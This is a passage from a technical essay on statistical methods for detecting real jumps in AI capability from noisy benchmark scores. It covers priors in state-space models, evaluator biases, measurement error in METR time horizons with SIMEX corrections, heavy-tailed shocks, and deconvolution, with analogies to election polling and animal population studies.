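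The developers also compared how well different versions of the model predicted held-out scores. The four-ability version beat the single-ability version by about 1,000 units of log-likelihood (standard error 33) and the version without ordering priors by 107 (standard error 18). The first result is strong evidence that a single number doesn't capture all the real patterns in the scores. Both results are weaker evidence about jumps, because a model can predict a missing score well from a system's other scores without accurately measuring the system's distance from the previous release.

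The model's predictive intervals were too wide, so actual scores fell near the middle too often. This can make large jumps look too rare, because a model that overestimates measurement error attributes too little of the variation to real progress. The wide intervals may therefore not be conservative for estimating jumps, although the developers describe them that way.

### How an assumption of progress changes a jump

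The prior on successors works like the transition equation of a state-space model, with the drift multiplied by the time since the previous release. Adding this equation to a benchmark model gives a state-space model with many scores per release. The estimate for each release then also draws on the scores of neighboring releases, which helps most when the release has few scores of its own. The equation can also distort the estimated increments between individual releases.

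The prior can hide a real jump. In the running example, the equation gives each increment a prior with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a release improves by 8 points, and its scores measure this improvement with a standard error of 2 points. The prior gets four times the weight of the scores, so the estimated increment is only 3.2 points, below the threshold of 5.

It can also create one. Suppose that a developer waits a year before its next release. At 10 points a year, the equation expects a gain of 10, with a variance of 5. The scores show a gain of only 2, with an error variance of 8. The estimate is then:

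(10/5 + 2/8)/(1/5 + 1/8) = 6.9 points

The release now counts as a jump, although its scores suggest that progress had nearly stopped. The four-ability index had this problem in practice. No frontier system had taken the benchmarks that best define legacy question answering, so the positions of recent systems on that scale came from the prior. The index's forecasts exclude the scale for this reason.

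A prior with heavier tails, such as a Student's t distribution, reduces the first problem. A normal prior shrinks every surprise by the same proportion, whatever its size, whereas a heavy-tailed prior leaves large, precisely measured surprises almost intact. To address the second problem, the analyst can refit the model without the time equation and check whether the jump remains. The ECI is a useful comparison because it uses flat priors, so its increments do not depend on an assumed trend.

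### Persistent biases and election polls

Models that combine election polls have much the same structure. Public support for a candidate changes a little from day to day, and each poll measures it with sampling error. But some pollsters consistently favor one party because of how they find respondents or phrase their questions. A poll model estimates a persistent bias for each pollster, which political scientists call a house effect. If one pollster always shows a candidate 2 points higher than others in the same week, the model subtracts most of that difference. Without this correction, the candidate would seem to gain support whenever that pollster published.

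An AI analyst can add a similar term for each evaluator or developer:

expected score = σ(α(C − D) + h)

Here h is the persistent bias. An h of 0.2 raises a score of 50% to about 55%, which looks like one extra point of capability if the slope is 0.2. A developer's bias cancels between two of its releases, but when the frontier passes from one developer to another, it creates a false jump or hides a real one.

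Partial pooling is useful here too, because evaluators rarely test many of the same systems. Suppose one evaluator's scores average 6 points higher than another's on four shared systems, with a standard error of 3 points. If differences between evaluators have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best estimate of the bias is half the observed difference, or 3 points.

The ECI has no bias terms. Many of its scores come from outside sources that used different setups for different systems, and the model treats those differences as benchmark noise. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and tries to limit the effect by using its own tests and independent leaderboards. A bias term would not fully solve this problem, because it could adjust a developer's published scores but not supply the withheld ones.

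*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for a related bias by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Systems seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size (the average p-value was 0.22), so the evidence for a bias is weak.

Bias terms in a poll model cannot correct an error that all the polls share. If every pollster favors the same candidate by 3 points, the polls agree with one another, so comparing them does not reveal the error. In the 2020 US presidential election, for example, most polls overstated Joe Biden's lead. Poll analysts eventually learn the size of such an error from the vote count. AI capability has no equivalent of an election result, so an error common to all benchmarks can go uncorrected indefinitely.

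### One number or several

There is good evidence that a single number captures most of the difference between AI systems. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the one-number model explained 81% of the variance on average. It also predicted METR's time horizons, which were not in its data, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks.

These results are less reassuring for studying jumps in capability, because they compare systems released over several years, during which nearly every ability improved. Two abilities that improved at different times would still correlate strongly over the whole period. A better test would be whether systems that improved unusually much in coding from one release to the next also improved unusually much in mathematics.

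The prediction errors suggest that this is often not true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the model predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude systems did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests working out where a picture was taken. Gemini systems tended to show the opposite pattern. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension, named "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

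If developers specialize, changing which benchmarks a system is tested on can look like a change in capability. A system at 110 in coding and 100 in mathematics would score about 110 on an index of coding benchmarks and about 105 on an even mixture. That difference could make two identical systems appear half a year of progress apart.

Kearns (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, arguing from Open LLM Leaderboard scores that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for model size. A statistical model that used size to predict several capabilities, and allowed for measurement error, fitted the scores better than a standard factor model. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than observational scaling laws, which extract capabilities from benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error.

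This finding weakens the argument that a strong common factor must represent one underlying ability, but it doesn't rule out general capability. Larger models may score higher on everything because size makes them more capable. The leaderboard also covers open models of very different sizes, so size probably accounts for more of the variation in scores there than among frontier systems.

The main drawback of using one number to study jumps is that it averages across abilities. If an index weights four abilities equally, a 10-point jump in one of them moves the index by only 2.5 points. Suppose the four vary independently and each has process variation with a standard deviation of 1 point and an excess kurtosis of 6. The index then has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and an excess kurtosis of 1.5, so its progress would look smoother and closer to normally distributed than progress in any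 of the abilities. Real abilities probably improve together to some extent, which would make the effect smaller.

Separate indexes are a partial solution. In Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a system's mathematics or software score comes only from benchmarks in that field. The method forces all fields to rise at the same overall pace, so it can show a sudden gain in one field but not which field is improving fastest over the long run. A system needs only two benchmarks in a field to get a score, so the errors can be large.

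A compromise is to give each system one general capability plus a deviation for each field, and to shrink the deviations toward zero. A system with few scores would then get nearly the same estimate in every field, while one with many scores could show a clear specialty. This model needs less data than one with four unrelated abilities, and it suits the current evidence better than either extreme. The estimate of general capability is adequate for tracking the long-run trend. Before treating a jump in that estimate as a general advance, an analyst should check that the jump appears in several fields and does not depend on which benchmarks the new system was tested on.

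## Correcting for errors in task lengths, compute and other explanatory variables

The trend models so far use release dates, which are exact, so they need no correction for error in the explanatory variable. Training compute (the number of calculations used to train a system), task length and capability indices are all estimates. Errors in them usually make a fitted slope too flat. In METR's time horizons, such errors can also make the best systems look more capable than they are.

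### How error flattens a slope

Suppose an outcome y depends on an explanatory variable x:

y = a + bx + e

In this section x can be any explanatory variable, such as compute. The analyst sees only x* = x + u, where the error u has a mean of zero and is independent of x and e. Least squares estimates the slope as the covariance of x* and y divided by the variance of x*. The covariance is bσx², because u has no connection with y. The variance is σx² + σu². With enough data, the estimated slope therefore settles at:

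b × σx²/(σx² + σu²)

Statisticians call this flattening attenuation, and they call the fraction the reliability of x*, written r below.

Suppose capability rises by 10 index points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Measured in powers of ten, true compute has a standard deviation of 1 across systems, and outside estimates of it have an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, a factor of about three. The reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the fitted slope is 8 points. If the analyst keeps only recent frontier systems, whose true compute has a standard deviation of 0.5, the reliability falls to 0.5 and the slope to 5. The slope falls only because the range of compute is narrower, but the analyst could easily mistake this for a fall in the returns to compute.

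When errors in measured compute flatten the fitted line, the variation in capability that the line no longer explains appears as scatter around it. In the first sample, this scatter has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so about one system in eight would lie more than 5 points above the line even if compute determined capability exactly. An analyst who defined jumps as departures from a compute trend would find many false ones.

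Error in one explanatory variable can also bias the coefficient of another. Suppose capability rises by 10 points a year, half of it because compute grows by half a power of ten and half for other reasons, such as better algorithms. Compute varies around its trend with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, and the compute estimates have an error of the same size. A regression on both compute and release date then attributes 2.5 points a year to compute and 7.5 to everything else. The regression can separate the effect of compute from that of release date only through compute's variation around its trend, and half of the measured variance around that trend is error. The coefficient of release date, which has no error, rises by the missing 2.5 points a year.

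The simplest correction divides the slope by r. It needs a value of σu from outside the regression, and the corrected slope is sensitive to that value. In the first sample, an analyst who set σu at 0.7 instead of 0.5 would get a corrected slope of 13.2 instead of 10.

The correction also assumes classical error, in which recorded values scatter around true ones. In Berkson error, true values scatter around recorded ones, for example when an analyst gives every model trained on a certain cluster of chips the same compute estimate. Berkson error adds scatter but does not bias the slope of a straight line, so dividing by r would make the slope too steep.

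### Capability indices as explanatory variables

Economists have begun to use capability indices to explain prices and sales. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly data from an online marketplace to study how fast AI models lose revenue to newer rivals. They regressed each model's log market share on its capability, price and other features. One extra standard deviation of capability multiplied a model's share by about fifteen.

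Zhang and colleagues' capability estimates have an average error of 0.11, and capability itself has a standard deviation of 0.81. But the regression compares models from the same developer after allowing for other features, which leaves a standard deviation of only 0.45. The researchers put the reliability of the estimates at 0.98 for all models and 0.93 for these narrower comparisons, so error flattens the slope by at most 7%. When they measured capability from agentic benchmarks alone, the slope fell by 30%. They expected some fall because a measure with fewer items is noisier.

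They also used a second capability index as an instrument. This method estimates the slope by dividing the covariance of the second index and the outcome by the covariance of the two indices. If the errors of the two indices are independent, they drop out of both covariances, and the slope is unbiased. The estimate changed only from 2.74 to 2.78. However, shared errors do not drop out, and both indices appear to be based on tests by the same evaluator. It is more reassuring that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different benchmarks, gave a slope within 11% of the original.

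In Zhu's price index for AI services, the treatment of error matters much more. One treatment, regression calibration, replaces each capability estimate with its expected true value:

calibrated value = group mean + r × (estimate − group mean)

r = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ² is the variance of true capability within the group and s is the standard error of the model's estimate. The main version groups models by the month they first had a price, with a τ² of 0.275. A model with the median standard error of 0.135 has an r of 0.94, so its estimate barely moves. The least precise estimate, with a standard error of 3.337, has an r of 0.02 and moves almost all the way to the group mean.

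Zhu estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell by 59% a year when ignoring the errors, 53% with calibration and 40% with a third treatment. The simple formula would not have predicted this order. Correcting for error should steepen the slope of price on capability, but calibration lowered the median slope from 1.00 to 0.82, probably because the errors are so unequal.

The third treatment replaces each capability estimate with random draws from its probability distribution. These draws work well for comparing two releases, as in the previous section, but they cause problems as an explanatory variable because each draw adds new error. When Zhu generated draws without using prices, the slope fell to 61% of its value with the original estimates. Draws used in a regression should come from a model that includes the outcome.

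### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most important case of this problem, because its explanatory variable is an estimate of how long each task takes a person. For each system, METR fits the chance of success on a task as:

p = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) is the main account of the fit and its weaknesses. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. At that β, making a task ten times longer divides the system's odds of success by about four.

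METR fits h and β separately for each system by maximum likelihood. It weights each task by the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that large families do not dominate the fit.

METR computes the confidence intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each sample. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the original tasks and 2.3 times the estimate on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has more long tasks. Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, admitted in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) to having no idea whether that system's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

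METR runs the bootstrap separately for each system. Kwa notes that the systems' results are correlated, so comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise than one would infer from their intervals. To estimate the error of an increment between two releases, an analyst should therefore draw the same tasks for both in each resample and subtract one log horizon from the other. This would still leave out errors in the human times, because every redrawn task keeps its recorded length.

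The shape of the curve can distort the results. Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalized steep curves. This tended to raise the horizons of strong systems and lower those of weak ones, so progress looked faster than it was. Correcting the mistake reduced recent horizons by up to 20%.

Failures on very short tasks can also, surprisingly, raise a model's estimated horizon. When Barry changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record was now better. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there force the curve to be flatter. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it.

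### Errors in human task times

METR estimates the length of most tasks by taking the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks have no usable timings, so METR relies on an expert's judgment instead.

Barry estimated the error of a single timed attempt from tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length. For expert estimates, Barry used tasks that had both an estimate and later timings, and found that about 80% fall within a factor of 4. These figures correspond to standard deviations of about 1.1 and 1.5 doublings. Averaging four attempts reduces the error to 0.6 doublings.

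In a logistic fit, errors in task length flatten the curve and also push estimated horizons away from the typical task length. Suppose true task lengths vary around a typical length of 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4 doublings, and recorded lengths have a reliability of 0.9. Measured in doublings, a task's expected true length is 10% closer to 30 minutes than its recorded length is. A system with a true horizon of 8 hours is 4 doublings above the typical length. It reaches 50% success at a recorded length 4/0.9 = 4.4 doublings above, so its horizon appears to be 10.9 hours. A system with a true horizon of 3.75 minutes appears to have one of 3 minutes, and the estimate for a system with a 30-minute horizon does not change.

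Classical error therefore stretches the whole series away from the typical length. In this example, every increment measured in doublings looks 11% too large. The 80% horizon can move the other way, because the errors also flatten the curve. If the 8-hour system has a true 80% horizon of 47 minutes, it will appear to be 43. (These figures use a normal curve, which is very similar to a logistic one.)

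Berkson error also flattens an S-shaped curve, which lowers the 80% horizon, but it doesn't change the 50% horizon. Whether the published 50% horizons need correcting therefore depends on how the errors arose. The error in timings of individual people is probably close to classical. The error in experts' estimates may be partly Berkson, if experts give similar estimates for tasks that differ in length.

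The problem is worst near the top of the suite, where METR has timings for few tasks. If true lengths between 8 and 30 hours are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is only about half a doubling, a third of the error in an expert estimate. Differences in recorded length among these tasks are therefore mostly noise. Barry thinks the recorded lengths of most of the longest tasks are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. As a crude test, Barry reduced every recorded length above 8 hours to 8 hours, and the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by 10% to 15%. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

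### Adding error in order to remove it

An analyst cannot remove the errors from the recorded lengths, but can add more and see what happens. This is the idea behind SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Barry applied it as follows:

1. Set the size of the existing error. In natural logarithms, Barry used a standard deviation of 0.78/√n for the mean of n timed attempts and 1.05 for an expert estimate, and treated the shortest group of tasks as exact.
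2. Multiply the task lengths by random factors whose error variance is k times the existing one. Do this 200 times for each value of k.
3. Refit the time horizon to each altered dataset.
4. Fit a curve to the results. Barry used horizon(k) = horizon(0) × exp(gk).
5. Set k to −1. The total error variance is (1 + k) times the original, so it is zero at that point. The corrected horizon is the observed one times exp(−g).

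The choice of curve affects how much of the lost slope the correction recovers. In the compute example, the true slope is 10 and the fitted slope is 8. Adding error with one or two times the original variance lowers the slope further, to 6.7 or 5.7, respectively. Extending Barry's type of curve back to k = −1 gives 9.5, while extending a straight line gives 9.1.

Barry's results for Claude Opus 4.6 with several success curves are below. The uncorrected figures are the corrected ones with the percentage change undone.

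| Success curve | Uncorrected 50% horizon | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11.9 hours | 7.6 hours | −36% | 76 minutes | +9% |
| Logistic capped at 99.5% success | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | −37% | 85 minutes | +11% |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | −6% | 90 minutes | −6% |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | −39% | 74 minutes | +9% |
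| Local regression | | No result | | 83 minutes | +23% |

The shared-slope model, which gives every system the same β, is much less sensitive to the errors, probably because one system's curve cannot flatten on its own. It also predicted results on unseen task families better than any alternative Barry tried. The four logistic and Weibull estimates ranged from 8.4 to 11.9 hours before correction and from 6.8 to 7.9 hours after it. This closer agreement is some evidence that the correction removes a real distortion. Local regression, which assumes no particular curve, gave no 50% estimate because some of the noisier fits never crossed 50%.

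The correction made little difference to the 50% horizon for systems before Claude Opus 4.5, so it could change the apparent size of the latest jump. The estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6, which is 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress at METR's post-2023 rate. Reducing only the Opus 4.6 estimate by 36% would halve the jump to about 0.6 doublings. The true effect is probably smaller, because the same correction might also lower the Opus 4.5 estimate.

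Barry warns readers not to rely too heavily on these numbers, because the extrapolation and the size and shape of the errors are uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contained, the horizon of Opus 4.6 increased by anywhere from zero to 150%. Barry concluded that the true correction for frontier systems could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The corrected horizons are also single estimates without intervals.

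Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of this. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the uncorrected horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7.2 hours. Most of that change comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor.

SIMEX also assumes that the errors already in the data are classical. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that SIMEX results cannot confirm this. Zhao studied whether agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, using a statistic that classical error inflates and Berkson error does not change. Adding error raises the statistic whichever kind is already present, so extrapolating back lowers it either way. If the existing error is Berkson, SIMEX would therefore make a correct value too low, by 5.5% in an example with an error of 1.13 doublings and by 9.9% with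 1.51. When Zhao applied Barry's error model to METR's data, the statistic fell for every frontier system, as it would with either kind of error.

### Errors that many tasks share

Independent errors in task lengths partly cancel across 228 tasks, but errors that shift all the lengths in the same direction do not. Kwa estimates that using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean of human times would raise the averages by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But an expert who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

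An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, so the increments between horizons, measured in doublings, don't change. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely affect the doubling time. Correcting for failed attempts would also have little effect on the increments. If it raised one horizon by 28% and the next by 47%, the increment between them would change by only 0.2 doublings.

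Errors that grow with task length are more serious when measuring jumps in progress. If METR's most skilled people worked on the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and recent progress would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Experts might equally have overestimated how long people would need for the long tasks that nobody timed, which would make recent progress look too fast. Kwa reports a colleague's concern that such errors could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

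### Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

The time a human takes to complete a task would be an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI even if it were measured without error. METR found that GPT-5, whose time horizon is a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, models this variation directly, using a Bayesian model that estimates the abilities of all systems and the difficulties of all tasks together. Each task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes humans, plus a random component specific to that task. One standard deviation of that component is equivalent to multiplying the task's length by 4.7, and two standard deviations to multiplying it by about 22.

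Some of this variation must come from errors in the human times, which Moss treats as exact. Assuming Barry's error sizes and three successful attempts per timed task, those errors would account for about a fifth of the variance. The rest would be real differences in difficulty, which better timings would not remove.

Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length has little effect on the 50% horizon but a large effect on the 80% horizon. Moss distinguishes the horizon for a task of average difficulty for its length from the horizon for a task picked at random. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon is 21 minutes for the average task and 0.8 minutes for the random one, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. Moss originally argued that METR's figures described average tasks and so were about ten times too high for random ones. METR's researchers replied that their curve is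 fairly close to the random-task version because they fit it to results on both easy and hard tasks, and Moss withdrew that part of the argument. Barry's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. Estimates of the 80% horizon thus depend heavily on the statistical model, so the 80% horizon is a poor series for detecting jumps.

Moss acknowledged that treating human times as exact makes the model's intervals too narrow. A data science student has since extended the model so that it also estimates each task's true human time from individual timings. The differences between the logarithms of people's times on the same task had an excess kurtosis of 8.2 and were skewed toward long times. A Student's t distribution fitted them clearly better than the normal distribution Barry had used.

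Such heavy tails make the geometric mean of a few timings unreliable. If three people take 1, 1.2 and 12 hours, the geometric mean is 2.4 hours, twice the median. A model with heavy-tailed errors would give the 12-hour attempt less weight. But this kurtosis is weak evidence about the tails of progress, because it describes individual human timings, while a horizon combines results from many tasks. Some of the kurtosis may also come from pooling tasks whose timings vary by different amounts.

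The student also tried a larger error for expert estimates, 1.25 in natural logarithms instead of 0.8, but it made little difference. Barry's value of 1.05 lies between the two.

### Equal multiples of time

The models above mostly assume that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve that could only rise and was the same for all systems. In their fuller model, each task also has its own deviation from the curve, and tasks in the same family share a deviation.

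Outside the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the fitted curve is close to a straight line. On task families left out of the fitting, both of their models had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic model on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these systems' new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Barry had also tried a flexible curve without success, but fitted a separate one to each system, which leaves much less data for each curve.

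Errors in human times could explain part of the flat stretch, because Nguyen and Fithian assume the times are accurate. A rough calculation suggests they can't explain all of it. If true lengths are evenly spread between 2 and 30 minutes on a logarithmic scale, they have a standard deviation of 1.1 doublings. A single timed attempt has an error of about the same size, so reliability in this range would be about one half with one timing per task and about three quarters with three. Errors of that size would make the curve noticeably less steep, but not nearly flat.

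Raising the horizon from 4 to 15 minutes changes the predicted success rate at every task length by less than other steps of similar size on the plot. A jump threshold stated in doublings therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of progress.

This problem seems to affect METR's published series less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the new model's own horizons did. Even where METR's method gets the time horizon wrong, it apparently produces something close to a measure of ability, because it forces a straight line through the flat stretch.

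The better estimate of the time horizon is therefore less useful for finding jumps in ability, because it moves quickly through the flat stretch of the relation between human time and difficulty. To compare increments, an analyst should use the abilities themselves, or METR's shared-slope horizons as an approximation. Neither choice helps beyond 30 hours, where the task suite ends. The relation could flatten again there or become steeper, and a fit to the current tasks would not show this.

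## Recovering the distribution of true jumps

To estimate how often large real advances occur, an analyst needs the whole distribution of the process variation w, because distributions with the same variance can have very different tails. The analyst can assume that w belongs to a particular family of distributions and estimate its parameters, or use deconvolution to work backward from the observed increments without assuming a family. Both methods need far more releases than the AI frontier has produced, but an assumed family can still help an analyst interpret individual scores.

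### Student's t shocks

The usual family for heavy tails is Student's t distribution. It has a scale σ, which sets its width, and a number of degrees of freedom ν, which sets how heavy its tails are. Its density is proportional to:

[1 + (w/σ)²/ν]^(−(ν+1)/2)

Far from the center, doubling the distance divides the tail probability by about 2^ν, or by 8 if ν is 3. A normal distribution's tails fall much faster. In an example from Anderson (2015), *Variance and extreme events in population ecology*, a draw with ν at 2 lands more than five scale units below the center 2% of the time, compared with about once in 3.5 million draws from a normal distribution. Above a ν of about 20, the two distributions are almost indistinguishable. Excess kurtosis is 6/(ν − 4) when ν is above 4 and has no finite value otherwise, so ν is the safer summary of very heavy tails.

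Student's t shocks in the capability equation allow for occasional breakthroughs, and in the measurement equation they allow for occasional bad evaluations. With these shocks in either equation or both, the normal Kalman filter no longer gives the right answer, because it applies the same gain to a surprise of 1 point as to a surprise of 10. In 1987 the statistician Genshiro Kitagawa showed how to replace it with a numerical calculation. The analyst stores a probability for each capability level on a fine grid. To predict the next release, the analyst spreads those probabilities out according to the distribution of w. When the score arrives, the analyst multiplies each probability by the likelihood of that score at that capability level. A backward pass then gives smoothed estimates.

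### One surprising score and the next two

A Student's t distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, so a mixture of two can approximate it in a hand calculation. Suppose every w and every e has a 95% chance of being ordinary, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a 5% chance of being exceptional, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The drift is still 2 points per release. Release 1 has a capability of 100, which the analyst knows almost exactly. Release 2 should therefore score about 102, but it scores 110.

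An 8-point surprise could come from an exceptional gain in capability or an exceptional measurement error. It is equally likely under each explanation, because the variance is 25 + 1 = 26 in both cases. The probability is 48% for a real gain alone, 48% for an error alone and 3% for both together. The best estimate of capability is 109.7 if the gain was real and 102.3 if the error was in the measurement. Averaging over all the possibilities gives 106, but the true capability is unlikely to be near that value.

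The analyst can tell the two explanations apart using the next two releases, which should score about 112 and 114 if the gain was real and about 104 and 106 if release 2 had a bad measurement. The table shows what the analyst would conclude about release 2 in each case.

| Scores so far | Chance of an exceptional real change at release 2 | Estimated capability of release 2 | Same estimate from a normal model |
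|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 52% | 106.0 | 106.0 |
| 110, 112 | 98.9% | 109.7 | 106.8 |
| 110, 112, 114 | 99.5% | 109.8 | 106.9 |
| 110, 104 | 3.0% | 102.3 | 105.2 |
| 110, 104, 106 | 2.3% | 102.2 | 105.1 |

Release 3 provides nearly all the information. Most of the doubt that remains after a score of 114 is about timing, since release 2 could have been measured badly just before a real jump at release 3. The normal model, with equal variances for w and e, does much worse. It splits the unexpected part of a score between progress and error whatever the next score is, so its estimates for a lasting rise and a one-off error are less than 2 points apart.

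Until a later score arrives, the estimate for release 2 depends almost entirely on the analyst's assumptions. If only progress (w) can be exceptional, the estimate is 109.7, and if only measurement error (e) can be, it is 102.3. Both assumptions also work badly with later scores. Under the first, scores of 110 and then 104 would imply a breakthrough followed by a collapse. Under the second, 110 and then 112 would imply two bad measurements in a row. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of shock to expect should therefore allow for both.

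The result also depends on the assumed frequencies. If exceptional gains occur at 1% of releases and exceptional errors still occur at 5%, the chance that the score of 110 reflects a real jump is only 17%. A score of 112 at release 3 would raise that chance to 97%, so the assumed frequencies matter much less after one more release.

The analyst does not need to wait for that release. If a second evaluation of release 2, with an independent error, also gave a score of 110, the chance of a real jump would rise from 52% to 99.5% under the original assumptions. Rerunning the same flawed questions would not have this effect.

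### Extreme events in animal populations

Ecologists have fitted a model of this kind to hundreds of series. Anderson wanted to know how often animal populations undergo "black swans", changes too extreme for a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. The main model was:

x(t) = λ + b x(t−1) + w(t)

Here x is the logarithm of population size, λ is a growth parameter, and w follows a Student's t distribution. Large populations tend to shrink back when b is below 1. When b equals 1, the equation is the same random walk with drift used for capability, and Anderson also fitted that version.

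The data came from the Global Population Dynamics Database. After removing unreliable records, such as those based on hunting harvests, Anderson had 609 population series for birds, mammals, insects, fish and a few other animals. The series ranged from 20 to 117 time steps, with a median of 26. Trevor Branch, a co-author of the later journal article, says in the University of Washington's *Black swan events strike animal populations* (2017) that no bigger data set exists for this question.

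Anderson classed a population as heavy-tailed if ν was more likely than not to be below 10. This applied to 7% of bird populations, 5% of mammal populations and 3% of insect populations in the main model, and to between 3% and 5% of all populations across the different versions. Science News' *Improbable ‘black swan’ events can devastate animal populations* reports that the published study put the overall figure at about 4%. Declines made up 87% of the extreme events. The article explains that declines dominate because animals can have only so many young in a year but can die at any rate. Extreme changes in AI capability are probably mostly improvements, because a developer can keep offering its old system if a new one is worse.

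The main model did not include measurement error, so Anderson tested the effect of assuming that the counts had a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, or about 20%. The median estimate of ν rose from below 10 to 10 or more in 8 of the 26 heavy-tailed populations, so almost a third of the apparent cases depended on treating the counts as exact. Anderson chose 0.2 from the upper end of the values used in simulation studies and did not estimate it for each population. The test therefore shows how sensitive the results are to measurement error but does not give a corrected number of heavy-tailed populations.

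A normal error distribution cannot account for gross mistakes. Anderson checked the original sources for the suspicious populations and found data-entry errors in three. In one, someone had typed 2 instead of 27, and in another, 7 instead of 47. On the logarithmic scale, the first mistake is 13 times the assumed standard deviation of the error. A model with normal measurement error would treat it as a real crash and recovery. A heavy-tailed measurement equation would have suited these cases, although checking the source was better still. Analysts of AI scores can do the same by reading the evaluation logs behind any apparent jump.

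A temporary change can also be real but misleading. In a letter about the published study, *Black-swan events* (2017), Youngflesh and Lynch asked whether some of the crashes were temporary emigration. If animals leave a survey area and later return, a count taken while they are away is correct for the area but understates the population. The AI equivalent would be a release that does badly because of a temporary fault in how its developer serves it.

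Anderson's simulations suggest that the method fails to detect heavy tails more often than it falsely detects them. With 50 or 100 time steps, a ν of 5 and no measurement error, it detected heavy tails in 39 of 40 simulated populations. Adding the error of 0.2 reduced the detection rate to 65% for series of 50 steps, and giving the model the correct size of the error hardly helped. The tests also made detection easier, because Anderson used only simulated series that contained suitably extreme events.

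Many short series contain no extreme event, so no method can detect heavy tails in them. With 200 or more direct draws from a t distribution, Anderson could estimate ν precisely. With small samples, the estimated tails were too light and the estimated scale was too large. In the real data, the expected probability of heavy tails also rose with series length, from 0.13 for 30 steps to 0.20 for 60.

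Anderson's prior gave a 7.7% chance that ν was below 10. When a series contains no information about its tails, the estimated probability stays close to that figure, and the population is classified as normal. Fitting the same model to the twelve increments of the ECI's reasoning-model frontier would mostly return the analyst's prior. A low estimated probability of heavy tails would therefore not be evidence that large jumps are rare.

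### Dividing out the error

Deconvolution avoids choosing a family for w. It relies on the characteristic function, which describes a distribution by its average response to waves of different frequencies. For a variable X and a frequency s:

φX(s) = E[exp(isX)]

If the distribution of X is symmetric around zero, its characteristic function at frequency s is the average of cos(sX). Low frequencies capture the broad shape of the distribution and high frequencies its fine detail. The values at all frequencies together determine the distribution completely.

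Let z be an observed increment minus the drift, so that z = w(t) + e(t) − e(t−1). As in the derivation of cumulants, the expectation for a sum of independent terms is the product of their separate expectations:

φz(s) = φw(s) × φe(s) × φe(−s)

Dividing both sides by the error terms gives the characteristic function of true progress:

φw(s) = φz(s) / [φe(s) φe(−s)]

If the errors are normal, the denominator is exp(−σe²s²). In the running example, φz(s) is exp(−1.5s²) and the denominator is exp(−s²), so dividing gives exp(−0.5s²). This is the characteristic function of a normal distribution with variance 1, which matches the distribution of true jumps in the example.

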